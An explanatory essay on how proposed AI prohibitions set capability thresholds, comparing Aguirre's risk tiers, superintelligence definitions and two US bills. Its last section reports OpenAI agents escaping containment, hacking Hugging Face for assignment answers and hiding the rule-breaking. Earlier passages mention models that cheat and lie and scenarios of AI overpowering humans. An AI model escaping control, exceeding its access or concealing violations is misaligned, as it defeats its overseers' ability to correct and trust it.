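# Setting the superhuman-capability threshold in AI prohibitions

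## The capability axis and where a line could fall on it

Some proposals for restricting dangerous AI use ability to decide which systems to cover. A government would ban, license or impose special liability on systems that can do certain kinds of work at a certain level, and would leave weaker systems to ordinary law. Most of these proposals target artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do the whole range of human mental work, or superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at essentially all of it. Both definitions compare AI with people, whose abilities vary. Before an inspector or a court could apply such a rule, its drafters would have to decide whether it begins at the ability of an average adult, a working professional, the best living specialist, or a large company full of specialists.

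Proposals to ban AI seldom make ability the only condition. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, and nobody campaigns to ban them. Advocates of a ban worry about high ability combined with other properties. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls on governments to close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general, and to encourage everything short of that combination.

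### Three properties and five tiers

Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level AI" because people vary so much at any given kind of mental work that no single human level exists. Ability also has many dimensions, so a machine that matched people on some of them would be far above on others and well below on the rest. He instead describes a system by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system can carry out many-step tasks without a person directing it. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can take on, including those for which nobody specifically trained it. Intelligence, the capability axis itself, is competence at cognitive tasks. In this scheme AGI stands for "autonomous general intelligence", the region where all three are high. In March 2025 Aguirre thought that only humans occupied it.

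Systems that lack one of the properties are familiar. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject may still do nothing until a person acts on the answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was extraordinarily good at Go and useless for anything else. Aguirre thinks societies can probably manage such tools, though not without effort. In his view, the full combination is different because it is what makes people so effective, and it would let a machine replace a person rather than only help one. He concedes in a footnote that pushing ability very hard along any one axis tends to raise the others. A developer who tries to avoid the danger zone by keeping a highly capable general system passive may therefore be only one or two modifications away from it.

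Two of Aguirre's instruments depend on the three properties (a third instrument, a hard cap on computing power, is a backstop). One of the two is a licensing scheme with five risk tiers, in which a system's tier depends mainly on how many of the properties it has to a "strong" degree.

| Tier | Trigger | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
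| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm below an authorized level, plus independent audits; approval wherever people can use the model |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The authority's advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the bound, and required specifications: cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values, robustness to malicious use |
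| RT-4 | Also exceeds 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define "strong" for autonomy, generality and intelligence, with examples of systems that do and don't qualify. Strong autonomy covers self-driving cars and financial trading bots but not GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Strong generality covers GPT-4 but not AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Strong intelligence covers AlphaFold and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, but not GPT-4 or Apple's assistant Siri. GPT-4 is therefore in RT-1, and o3, which is general and expert but not autonomous, is in RT-2.

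RT-3 is nominally a licensing tier, but how close it comes to a ban depends on the proof required. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before the essay, set out the same tiers with stricter requirements at the top. The developer of an RT-3 system would need formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that it will never resist being turned off. Aguirre's version requires a guaranteed bound on risk, which is somewhat looser. Nobody had offered either kind of assurance for a highly capable, general and autonomous system, so in practice RT-3 would work as a prohibition until somebody did. The tiers also don't depend only on how many strong properties a system has. Aguirre says that an expert virology system, even a narrow and passive one, probably belongs in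 a higher tier than its single strong property would give it.

The other instrument is liability. Aguirre would treat building and running a highly general, capable and autonomous system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a US legal category that covers work with explosives. The developer would owe damages for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness (strict liability), and an injured person could pursue any of the firms behind the product, which would then divide the damages among themselves (joint and several liability). Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer would instead face ordinary, fault-based liability if it showed that the system fits one of five safe harbors: it used far less computing power than the cap; it is "weak"; it is "narrow", with a fixed and limited set of tasks; it is "passive", unable even after modest modification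 to act or to do complex work without direct human involvement; or its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable. Credible estimates are enough for the computing-power harbor, but for the others an agency or accredited auditor must approve a safety case from the developer.

### Three capability lines in one essay

The word "expert" runs through all of this, but Aguirre attaches it to three different lines, each with its own legal job.

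The line for prohibition is "full" AGI, which the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* in Keep the Future Human defines as a system able to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks "at or above top human expert level", acquire new skills and transfer them to new fields. Aguirre stresses that this is a high bar. No person meets it, since no one is a leading surgeon, litigator and number theorist at once, and he likens it to the combined ability of a large collection of top experts. The chapter's table of terms is looser, requiring "roughly all" intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level and omitting the word "top". In medicine, that lowers the standard from the best diagnostician in a country to a competent hospital doctor.

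The licensing line is strong intelligence, which means matching human experts on the tasks the model does best and, for a general model, "across a broad range of tasks". The liability line is the weak safe harbor, which covers a system that is roughly below human expert level "at the tasks for which it is intended". One line therefore depends on performance at nearly every task, one on the system's best tasks, and one on the tasks its maker intended.

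Suppose a company builds an agent that writes software as well as a typical professional engineer and does everything else, from tax advice to biology, about as well as an average adult. People can give it any kind of job, including kinds nobody trained it for, and it works for days without supervision. It is highly autonomous and general on any reading, so whether a prohibition covers it depends on where the line falls on the capability axis.

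The agent is not full AGI under either wording of the definition, because it is expert in one field and the definition requires expertise in roughly all of them. This would be true even if it became the best programmer alive.

Strong intelligence is harder to judge because of the clause about general models. The agent matches experts at what it does best, but whether it does so across a broad range of tasks depends on what counts as broad. If a broad range means several professions, the agent fails the test. Its two remaining strong properties put it in RT-2, and the company must register the training run and later submit a safety case and audits. But programming includes web pages, cryptography, and the control software of power stations, and a regulator could reasonably call that broad. The agent would then be strong in all three properties, which puts it in RT-3 and requires an approved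 plan before training starts. Aguirre's own example favors the several-professions reading without settling the question. He counts o3 as strong, and his table of terms describes o3 with tools as possibly at expert level "at least for mathematics, programming, and some hard sciences". A handful of fields was apparently enough, but one probably is not, and two or three could go either way.

On the several-professions reading, the clause also has the odd consequence that an agent can lose its strong intelligence rating by gaining knowledge. If the agent could only program, it would be a narrow system whose best task is at expert level, so it would be strong in autonomy and intelligence but weak in generality. If it regained its average knowledge of everything else, it would gain strong generality and lose strong intelligence, though its programming skill would be the same. A regulator worried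 about automated hacking, for example, would have reason to think the second version at least as dangerous as the first, and both would be in RT-2.

The agent is general and autonomous, so it cannot qualify for the narrow or passive safe harbors. The weak harbor depends on a system's intended use, which the company partly controls. If the company sells the agent as a programmer, it performs at expert level at its intended task and is not weak, but if the company sells the same agent as a household assistant, it performs below expert level at almost all its intended tasks, and the company can at least argue that it is weak. Aguirre does not specify whether a single expert skill among hundreds of intended uses would defeat that argument, and the qualifier "roughly" lets an auditor decide either way. The passive harbor prevents one such maneuver by taking into account what the system could do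 after modest modification, but the weak harbor has no matching clause.

The lines can also disagree about an agent whose skill is even across fields. An agent at the level of a typical professional in every field clearly has strong rather than weak intelligence. It counts as full AGI under the definition in the table of terms, but not under the one in the main text, because it is not a top expert at anything.

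These questions matter in practice because much of today's frontier AI may be past some of the lines and short of others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reports that costly AI runs have already converted a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If o3 was strong in intelligence in early 2025, and if a system that does this sort of work with little supervision is strong in autonomy, then RT-3 already covers existing systems. The paper also states that current models, though superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough to match even the median human across most cognitive tasks. If that is right, the full-AGI line covers no existing system.

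### The ladder of human-relative levels

"Expert" and "top expert" are everyday terms, and a drafter who wanted something firmer would probably use percentiles. Most later schemes build on or challenge the one in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), also from Google DeepMind. That scheme has separate ratings for performance and generality, and each performance level is defined relative to people. With one level added at the bottom and one at the top, these levels form a scale of places where a legal line could fall.

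| Rung | The system does at least as well as | Nearest level in the 2023 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Average | An ordinary adult | Emerging, about the level of an unskilled person |
| Expert | A typical qualified professional | Competent (50th percentile of skilled adults); the level named Expert (90th) is higher |
| Top-human | The best individuals in the field | Virtuoso (99th percentile of skilled adults) |
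| Superhuman | Every individual human, and better | Superhuman (outperforms 100% of humans) |
| Better than organizations | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts, and better | None |

The percentiles look more exact than they are. The middle levels compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so "Competent" at the piano means as good as the median pianist, not the median adult, who cannot play at all. Even specialists don't always keep the two groups separate. Genewein and colleagues equate their own notion of AGI, "median human-level" ability on most cognitive tasks, with the Competent level. The steps near the top are also larger than they look. In a profession of a million people, ten thousand are still better than a system at the 99th percentile, while none are better than a superhuman system. A ban that begins at "top human expert level" could start almost anywhere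 between those two points.

The gap is also hard to measure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a system's score on each of ten mental faculties with the distribution of scores from a large sample of people. They considered requiring the system to reach the highest human score in the sample but prefer the 99th percentile, partly because the error margin on a maximum is hard to estimate. They add that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

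Morris and colleagues rated a system's breadth separately from its performance, and left open how broad a general system must be. On their scale, AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow. They did not set the share of tasks that a general system must pass at a given level, but expected it to be very high and still short of 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others. Aguirre's "essentially all" and "broad range" are vague in the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for classifying AI systems, records the further criticism that the 2023 scheme allows only two values for breadth, narrow and general, and that the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have proposed five degrees instead.

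The 2023 work by Morris and colleagues rates autonomy on its own scale, with six levels from no AI at all to a fully autonomous agent. They treat autonomy largely as a choice that designers and users make about a product, which greater ability makes possible but does not require. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. He might therefore give a high autonomy rating to a model that its maker offers only as a question-answering service, while Morris and colleagues might rate it low.

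The highest level of capability needs a fixed benchmark. Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They note that better tools make such groups more capable, up to the absurd case in which the humans first build a superintelligence and then ask it for the answer. They therefore limit the experts to the technology of 2010. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Aguirre's superintelligence also belongs at this level. His full AGI fits awkwardly just below it, since it matches top humans in each field and exceeds any individual across all fields combined.

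The term AGI cannot set a threshold by itself, because people define it at different levels of capability. Genewein and colleagues start it at the level of the median human, while Aguirre starts full AGI at the level of top experts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts it at the level of a well-educated adult and expressly rejects a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such adults know between them. In September 2026 Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he gave no definition, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected for that reason within hours.

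Real systems have no single place on the ladder because their profiles are jagged, with abilities far above human level in some fields and far below it in others. Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten equally weighted mental abilities and gave it full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, none for storing new long-term memories, and 57% overall.

A system can occupy two rungs on a single task, because its peak performance, the best result it produces over many attempts, may be much better than its reliable performance, the result a user can count on from one attempt. Burnell and colleagues note that repeated runs of the same task can produce very different results, especially when the task has many steps. Aguirre calculates that a worker who gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a twenty-step job correctly only about half the time.

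## Position one: prohibit only AI that outperforms all humans at nearly everything

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence that tens of thousands of people have since signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. In a preamble, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is a higher threshold than Aguirre's full AGI, which only has to match top experts.

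The signers agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Steve Wozniak of Apple, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. The statement had 32,214 signers when Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* why he had signed. *From Slaves to Synths?*, by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), gives a figure of about 68,000 in late 2025.

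The institute released a US poll with the statement. In it, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% is a better measure of support for the ban. If Tegmark subtracted the 5% from 100%, he overstated the result, because the remaining 95% includes people who have no opinion or want only modest rules for chatbots.

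The signers did not specify who would judge whether a consensus is broad enough or public support strong enough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. On his reading, it works like drug approval, where a new drug is not allowed until the evidence is good enough.

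### "Significantly", "all humans" and "essentially all"

Other writers define superintelligence with different qualifiers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, applied it to an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence is coming soon*, from AI Myths, quotes another Bostrom definition that covers only "many very general cognitive domains". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", as their colleagues Scher, Abecassis et al. (2026) summarize it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal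 scholar Noam Kolt (2026) uses the term for AI agents that "can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities".

| Definition | Margin | Humans compared | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "Significantly" | All | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| The institute's announcement of it, in Hardin | None | All | Most cognitive tasks |
| Bostrom | "Greatly" | Humans, unspecified | Virtually all domains of interest |
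| Bostrom, second wording | "Greatly" | The best current minds | Many very general domains |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | "Substantially" | Humans, unspecified | All cognitive tasks |
| Kolt | None | Humans, unspecified | Cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, "generally" |

The word "significantly" excludes systems that are only slightly better than people. In an older scale from *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky (2016) calls a system weakly superhuman if it beats every human most of the time, and strongly superhuman if it beats every human by a significant margin. A system that slightly outperformed the best human in every field, including chemistry, negotiation and programming, would exceed full AGI but still not meet the statement's definition.

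Such a system might not stay narrowly ahead for long. MIRI argues that AI already writes prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people, and that it would keep this advantage once it could do everything the smartest humans can. Bostrom counts superior speed as one way to outperform humans. If a regulator did the same, any system that matched the best people at everything would already significantly outperform them, and the word "significantly" would exclude almost nothing. If only the quality of the work counted, the word could exclude a great deal. The preamble does not settle whether speed counts.

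"All humans" sets the comparison at the best person in the world for each task, so a system as good as a typical professional in every field would stay legal. The phrase could also mean all humans working together. Bhatti (2025), in *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, writes of systems that would surpass "our entire species combined", a far higher threshold. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good compared his "ultraintelligent machine" with individuals, describing it as surpassing "any man however clever".

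"Essentially all" allows a system to have some weaknesses and still count as superintelligent. Under a strict "all", a single weakness would exempt a dangerous system. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* gives the example of a machine that surpasses every human at everything except fine cooking, and could still conquer the earth. Yudkowsky's older definition addresses a related problem, which is that people already do some tasks perfectly. No system can significantly outperform a competent human at tic-tac-toe, so he requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal at each task.

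The word "essentially" allows an exception for cooking, but it is less clear what other exceptions it allows. Jeffrey Ladish, another signer, explains the definition as AI that can outthink humans in "all strategic domains", such as persuasion, hacking, research and politics. A system might do that and still write mediocre novels, misread photographs and teach small children badly. Ladish's concern clearly covers such a system, but an inspector who counted tasks one by one might have to permit it. The institute's announcement lowers the requirement to "most" tasks, which a system could meet while still being worse than people at a large minority of them.

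Kolt's definition would lower the threshold much further. He studies what happens to courts and contracts when AI agents take part in them, rather than proposing a ban, so he needs neither a margin over humans nor a comparison with the best people. His wording is close to a definition he quotes from OpenAI, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A legislature that banned "superintelligence" using Kolt's definition would in effect ban what OpenAI calls AGI. Chesterman's wording varies within a single chapter, from AI that surpasses humans "in every domain" to AI that does so in "almost all meaningful fields".

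### Reasons for a line this high

This threshold follows from an argument about extinction that Scher and colleagues set out. Developers build AI systems through automated training, which adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the result well enough to know what goals a system has or to install chosen ones. Systems trained this way already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. People can survive and correct such failures while the systems are weak, but they could not correct a system able to overpower them. Such a system might kill everyone deliberately to stop humans from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

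Scher and colleagues also worry about mass unemployment, war, AI-assisted bioweapons and extreme concentrations of power, but they think humanity would probably survive those. They concede that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence because a mistake with it would be irreversible. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, makes a similar distinction in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas a superintelligence could do all three.

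The argument, if sound, shows that superintelligence is dangerous enough to ban, but not that anything weaker is safe. Yudkowsky himself warned in a 2016 entry that most alignment problems should appear before full superintelligence, so the assumption of superintelligence is "usually sufficient but will rarely be necessary" to produce them. A review of the book in Lawfare treats the argument itself as unproven. The reviewer says it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

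A high threshold also leaves useful products legal. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the statement, wants AI tools that cure diseases "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari says superintelligence is unnecessary for the benefits people want. But a high threshold leaves some dangerous products legal too. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. He quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Mythos is not better than every human at essentially everything, so the statement's ban would not cover it. Miotti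 accepts that governments need other rules for such models, but thinks those rules do not address the larger threat.

The third reason is political. People who would ban much weaker systems can support a ban on superintelligence, and so can people who welcome everything short of it. Mowshowitz, for example, refused to sign the institute's 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he signed the 2025 statement. Soares signed it too, although he would have written it differently. Browne and Miotti extend the reasoning to governments, arguing that no state gains if anyone, itself included, builds something that no state can control.

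However, some signers may agree only on the statement's wording. In comments that Hardin collected, Bengio warns of AI that could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks", a much lower threshold than the statement's. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the US National Security Council, writes about AGI. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt says that what companies mean by superintelligence is AI that imitates humans, grooms children and sells advertising. These signers all oppose what the leading companies are doing, but a drafter could not infer from their signatures that they want the same legal line.

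### Whether the ban would come too late

The main objection to the highest line is that it would take effect too late. Inspectors can usually seize a banned product after it appears, but if the extinction argument is right, nobody could seize a superintelligence. A law that takes effect only when a system passes the test would then fail in the case that justifies it. A system slightly below the line may also be able to produce one that crosses it. Scher and colleagues expect that AI able to automate AI research could produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years, and they cite median forecasts by independent experts that place such automation between 2028 and 2033.

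Regulators also might not notice AI approaching this threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that human brains are three or four times larger than those of our nearest relatives and similar in gross anatomy, yet a series of small enlargements produced an enormous gap in ability. They conclude that nobody knows how far AI is from a comparable threshold.

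Supporters of the ban answer that it applies to development, so it takes effect before there is anything to test. Mowshowitz interprets the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. This would cover a company's final training run if someone correctly estimated its chance of producing superintelligence beforehand. But it might not cover training an automated researcher that later designs a superintelligence. The proximate cause would arguably be the design work, and by then people may have lost the ability to stop it.

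Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. States would promise not to develop superintelligence or "seek to develop" it, and not to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. Proving what a company is seeking would be hard. Sam Altman has called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else, but a firm facing prosecution could stop using the word. The draft therefore presumes that work exceeding the treaty's limits without authorization from a new international agency is aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it restricts the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

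The presumption largely answers the objection, but it makes the ban broader in practice. The treaty would still forbid superintelligence, but companies would run into much lower limits. The MIRI agreement would cap computing power, stopping new training at scales some existing models have already passed. People could go on using those models, but the ban would prevent many future tools. Mowshowitz hopes for a lighter version. He points out that the statement's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence for years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable ban should barely affect them in the meantime. Miotti thinks waiting has risks too, because better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could eventually make the work too small to monitor.

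### Critics of the definition

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, has pressed this tension hardest. In the exchanges that Mowshowitz reports, Ball says he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for never building superintelligence. He worries about the condition that developers must first prove it safe, because he doesn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He expects that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", since it would need a global body with enormous power. Marketing AI Institute quotes him calling government-only control of the technology "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. That label is wrong given the statement's wording, but it better describes a treaty that caps most large training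 runs.

Tegmark replied that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to apply. Ball's argument is stronger when it comes to drafting a law, because an employer can check a child's age before work starts, while a developer learns what a model can do only during or after training. Tegmark's point still works as a defense of the statement, which is a demand rather than a statute. The blogger Scott Alexander defends it similarly, arguing that people first establish that they share a goal and then work out specific plans.

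Other critics doubt that a law can rest on the underlying concept. Chesterman thinks a prohibition might drive development underground or offshore, and that law cannot easily define likeness to a human mind in computational terms, though he acknowledges existing bans on human cloning and on biological and chemical weapons. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, objects that warnings about superintelligence rely on intuitions about intelligence with no technical definition. Both objections about definition apply less to the statement than to looser talk of machine minds, because the statement's definition refers to performance on tasks, which people can at least try to measure. A review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. Their draft treaty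 is open to a similar charge, since it defines superintelligence as AI capable of destroying humanity. A law can define its target by the danger, as laws on explosives do, but the definition is not evidence that any particular research program will produce such an AI.

Ball and Tegmark returned to the question in a debate in November 2025. In Bhatti's account, Ball again attacked the definition, and Tegmark answered that governments could write rules against particular harms without defining superintelligence. That would avoid the drafting problem but would also give up the capability threshold.

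## Position two: prohibit AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks

If a ban on superintelligence would come too late, lawmakers could lower the line to human level, so that developers had to stop while people could still switch the system off. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have proposed such a line for US law. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary published on September 3, 2026, define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". It need only do so "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level counts as well. (A separate definition covers systems able to disempower humanity, whatever their other skills.)

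The bill therefore uses "superintelligence" for a much lower level of ability than the Statement on Superintelligence does. The statement covers only AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially everything, whereas the bill's summary also includes AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks.

### The bill and its status

The sponsors introduced the bill on September 23, and the full text is now public as S. 5493. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that this means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. The pause would start at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had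 written its rules. After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

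The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress because the Republican majorities have struggled to agree even on milder AI rules (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The introduced text also seems to set a higher threshold than the summary did. Stan describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks", Cappelletti describes one that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call describes one that exceeds human cognition across domains. If these accounts are exact, the sponsors dropped "match" and replaced "a broad range" with "most" in under three weeks. But reporters simplify, and so did the sponsors. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial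 Superintelligence*, the press release that accompanied the summary, Sanders' office wrote of systems that "surpass human intelligence", although the summary also included systems that only match it. Loose paraphrase is a less likely explanation for the change from "a broad range" to "most".

### What the summary's definition covers

The summary is still the clearest official version of a ban at parity, and each of its phrases affects which systems would be illegal.

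Any system that exceeds people also matches them, so a ban on systems that "match" people covers both. The choice of word matters most when results are close. Suppose lawyers average 71 on a test of legal reasoning and a model scores 70, with an error margin of three points. An inspector could not show that the model was better than lawyers, so a ban only on systems that "exceed" people would leave it legal. Under "match", the same result would be good evidence of a violation. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans, so it could violate this rule before reaching its publicly stated goal of building AGI.

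The summary does not specify which humans it means. The agent described earlier programs as well as a typical professional engineer and does everything else about as well as an average adult. It would be illegal if the comparison is with average adults, because it matches or beats them at nearly everything, but probably legal if the comparison is with professionals, because it matches them in only one field. If the comparison is with the best individuals, the company could raise all the agent's skills to professional level and still sell it.

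"Human performance" without a qualifier usually means what people can normally do, which suggests a comparison with the average adult. A judge might still choose a more demanding comparison, because US courts tend to resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The ban's threshold would then be higher than its sponsors intended.

"A broad range" need not be a majority. A system equal to people in thirty occupations out of a hundred arguably has a broad range of abilities, but it would not meet a threshold of "most", let alone "essentially all". The "or" in "domains or tasks" may widen the definition further. A hospital system that read scans, interpreted blood tests, chose drug doses and wrote discharge letters as well as doctors do would work in a single domain but perform many tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that it met the definition. Under Aguirre's licensing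 scheme, the same product would probably count as a narrow tool. The summary's definition also does not mention autonomy, so a model that only answers questions could qualify.

The clause about modification closes a loophole. Without it, a developer could disconnect a model's tools or train it to refuse certain work, then sell it as a weaker system that customers could quickly restore. Aguirre's safe harbor for passive systems has a similar clause for the same reason. But the summary does not specify who must find the modification easy. With a week of further training, a large laboratory might bring out an ability that a hobbyist never could. Modification can also become easier after release, as outside programmers write better software for directing the model. A model could be legal when its maker published it and illegal a year later, even if the maker had not changed it. If the maker had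 let people download the weights, it could not recall the copies.

### The definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already introduced a bill that defined superintelligence as AI that matches human ability, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). According to its opening section, "the United States must establish a secure testing and evaluation program" because AI is advancing toward human-level ability "in virtually all domains".

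The bill's definition of artificial superintelligence requires less breadth. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the term covers AI that works by itself for long periods in open-ended settings and can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance in most domains. Such a system could also "potentially modify itself" to escape human control.

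| Text | Comparison with humans | Range | Other conditions | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar summary | Match or exceed | A broad range of domains or tasks | None | Permanent ban |
| Sanders-Casar bill as introduced, in Stan's account | Beat | Most domains or tasks | None | Permanent ban |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, in Legisletter's account | Match or exceed | Most domains | Long autonomous operation; possible self-modification | Federal testing |

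Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is close to Aguirre's three-part idea of danger because it requires autonomy as well as ability and breadth. It would exclude the question-answering model that Sanders and Casar's summary might cover. The word "potentially" makes the condition on self-modification weaker than it looks, since any agent that programs well might be able to rewrite some of the software around it.

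The two bills also use their definitions for very different purposes. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would direct the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, as part of that program, to assess the risk of superintelligence, but it would not ban superintelligence. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department would also have to develop options for extreme cases, including nationalization. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and it has not advanced since. In a testing program, a loose definition mostly wastes money and time, because an official who wrongly suspects that a system is superintelligent orders more tests. The same mistake under Sanders and Casar's bill could send an engineer to prison or close a company.

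### Reasons for stopping at parity

Supporters of a ban at human level want to halt development before AI becomes smarter than humans, and they doubt that anyone could halt it afterward. Sanders told Cappelletti that he worries about a system that "when it becomes smarter than human beings could act independently of human control". If that could happen soon after a system passes human level, a ban that starts well above human level would not prevent it. The interval could be short if Scher and colleagues are right about automated AI research.

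The sponsors also argue that developers are already losing control. Sanders' office cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in the largest case, more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment. The agents told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules and tried to hide it. According to Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

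These incidents are good evidence against waiting for a system that beats everyone at everything. They are weaker evidence for drawing the line at human parity, because the models involved may well have been below human level at many kinds of work. They were dangerous because they were skilled at hacking and free to act in large numbers. A drafter guided mainly by these incidents might base the line on those factors instead.

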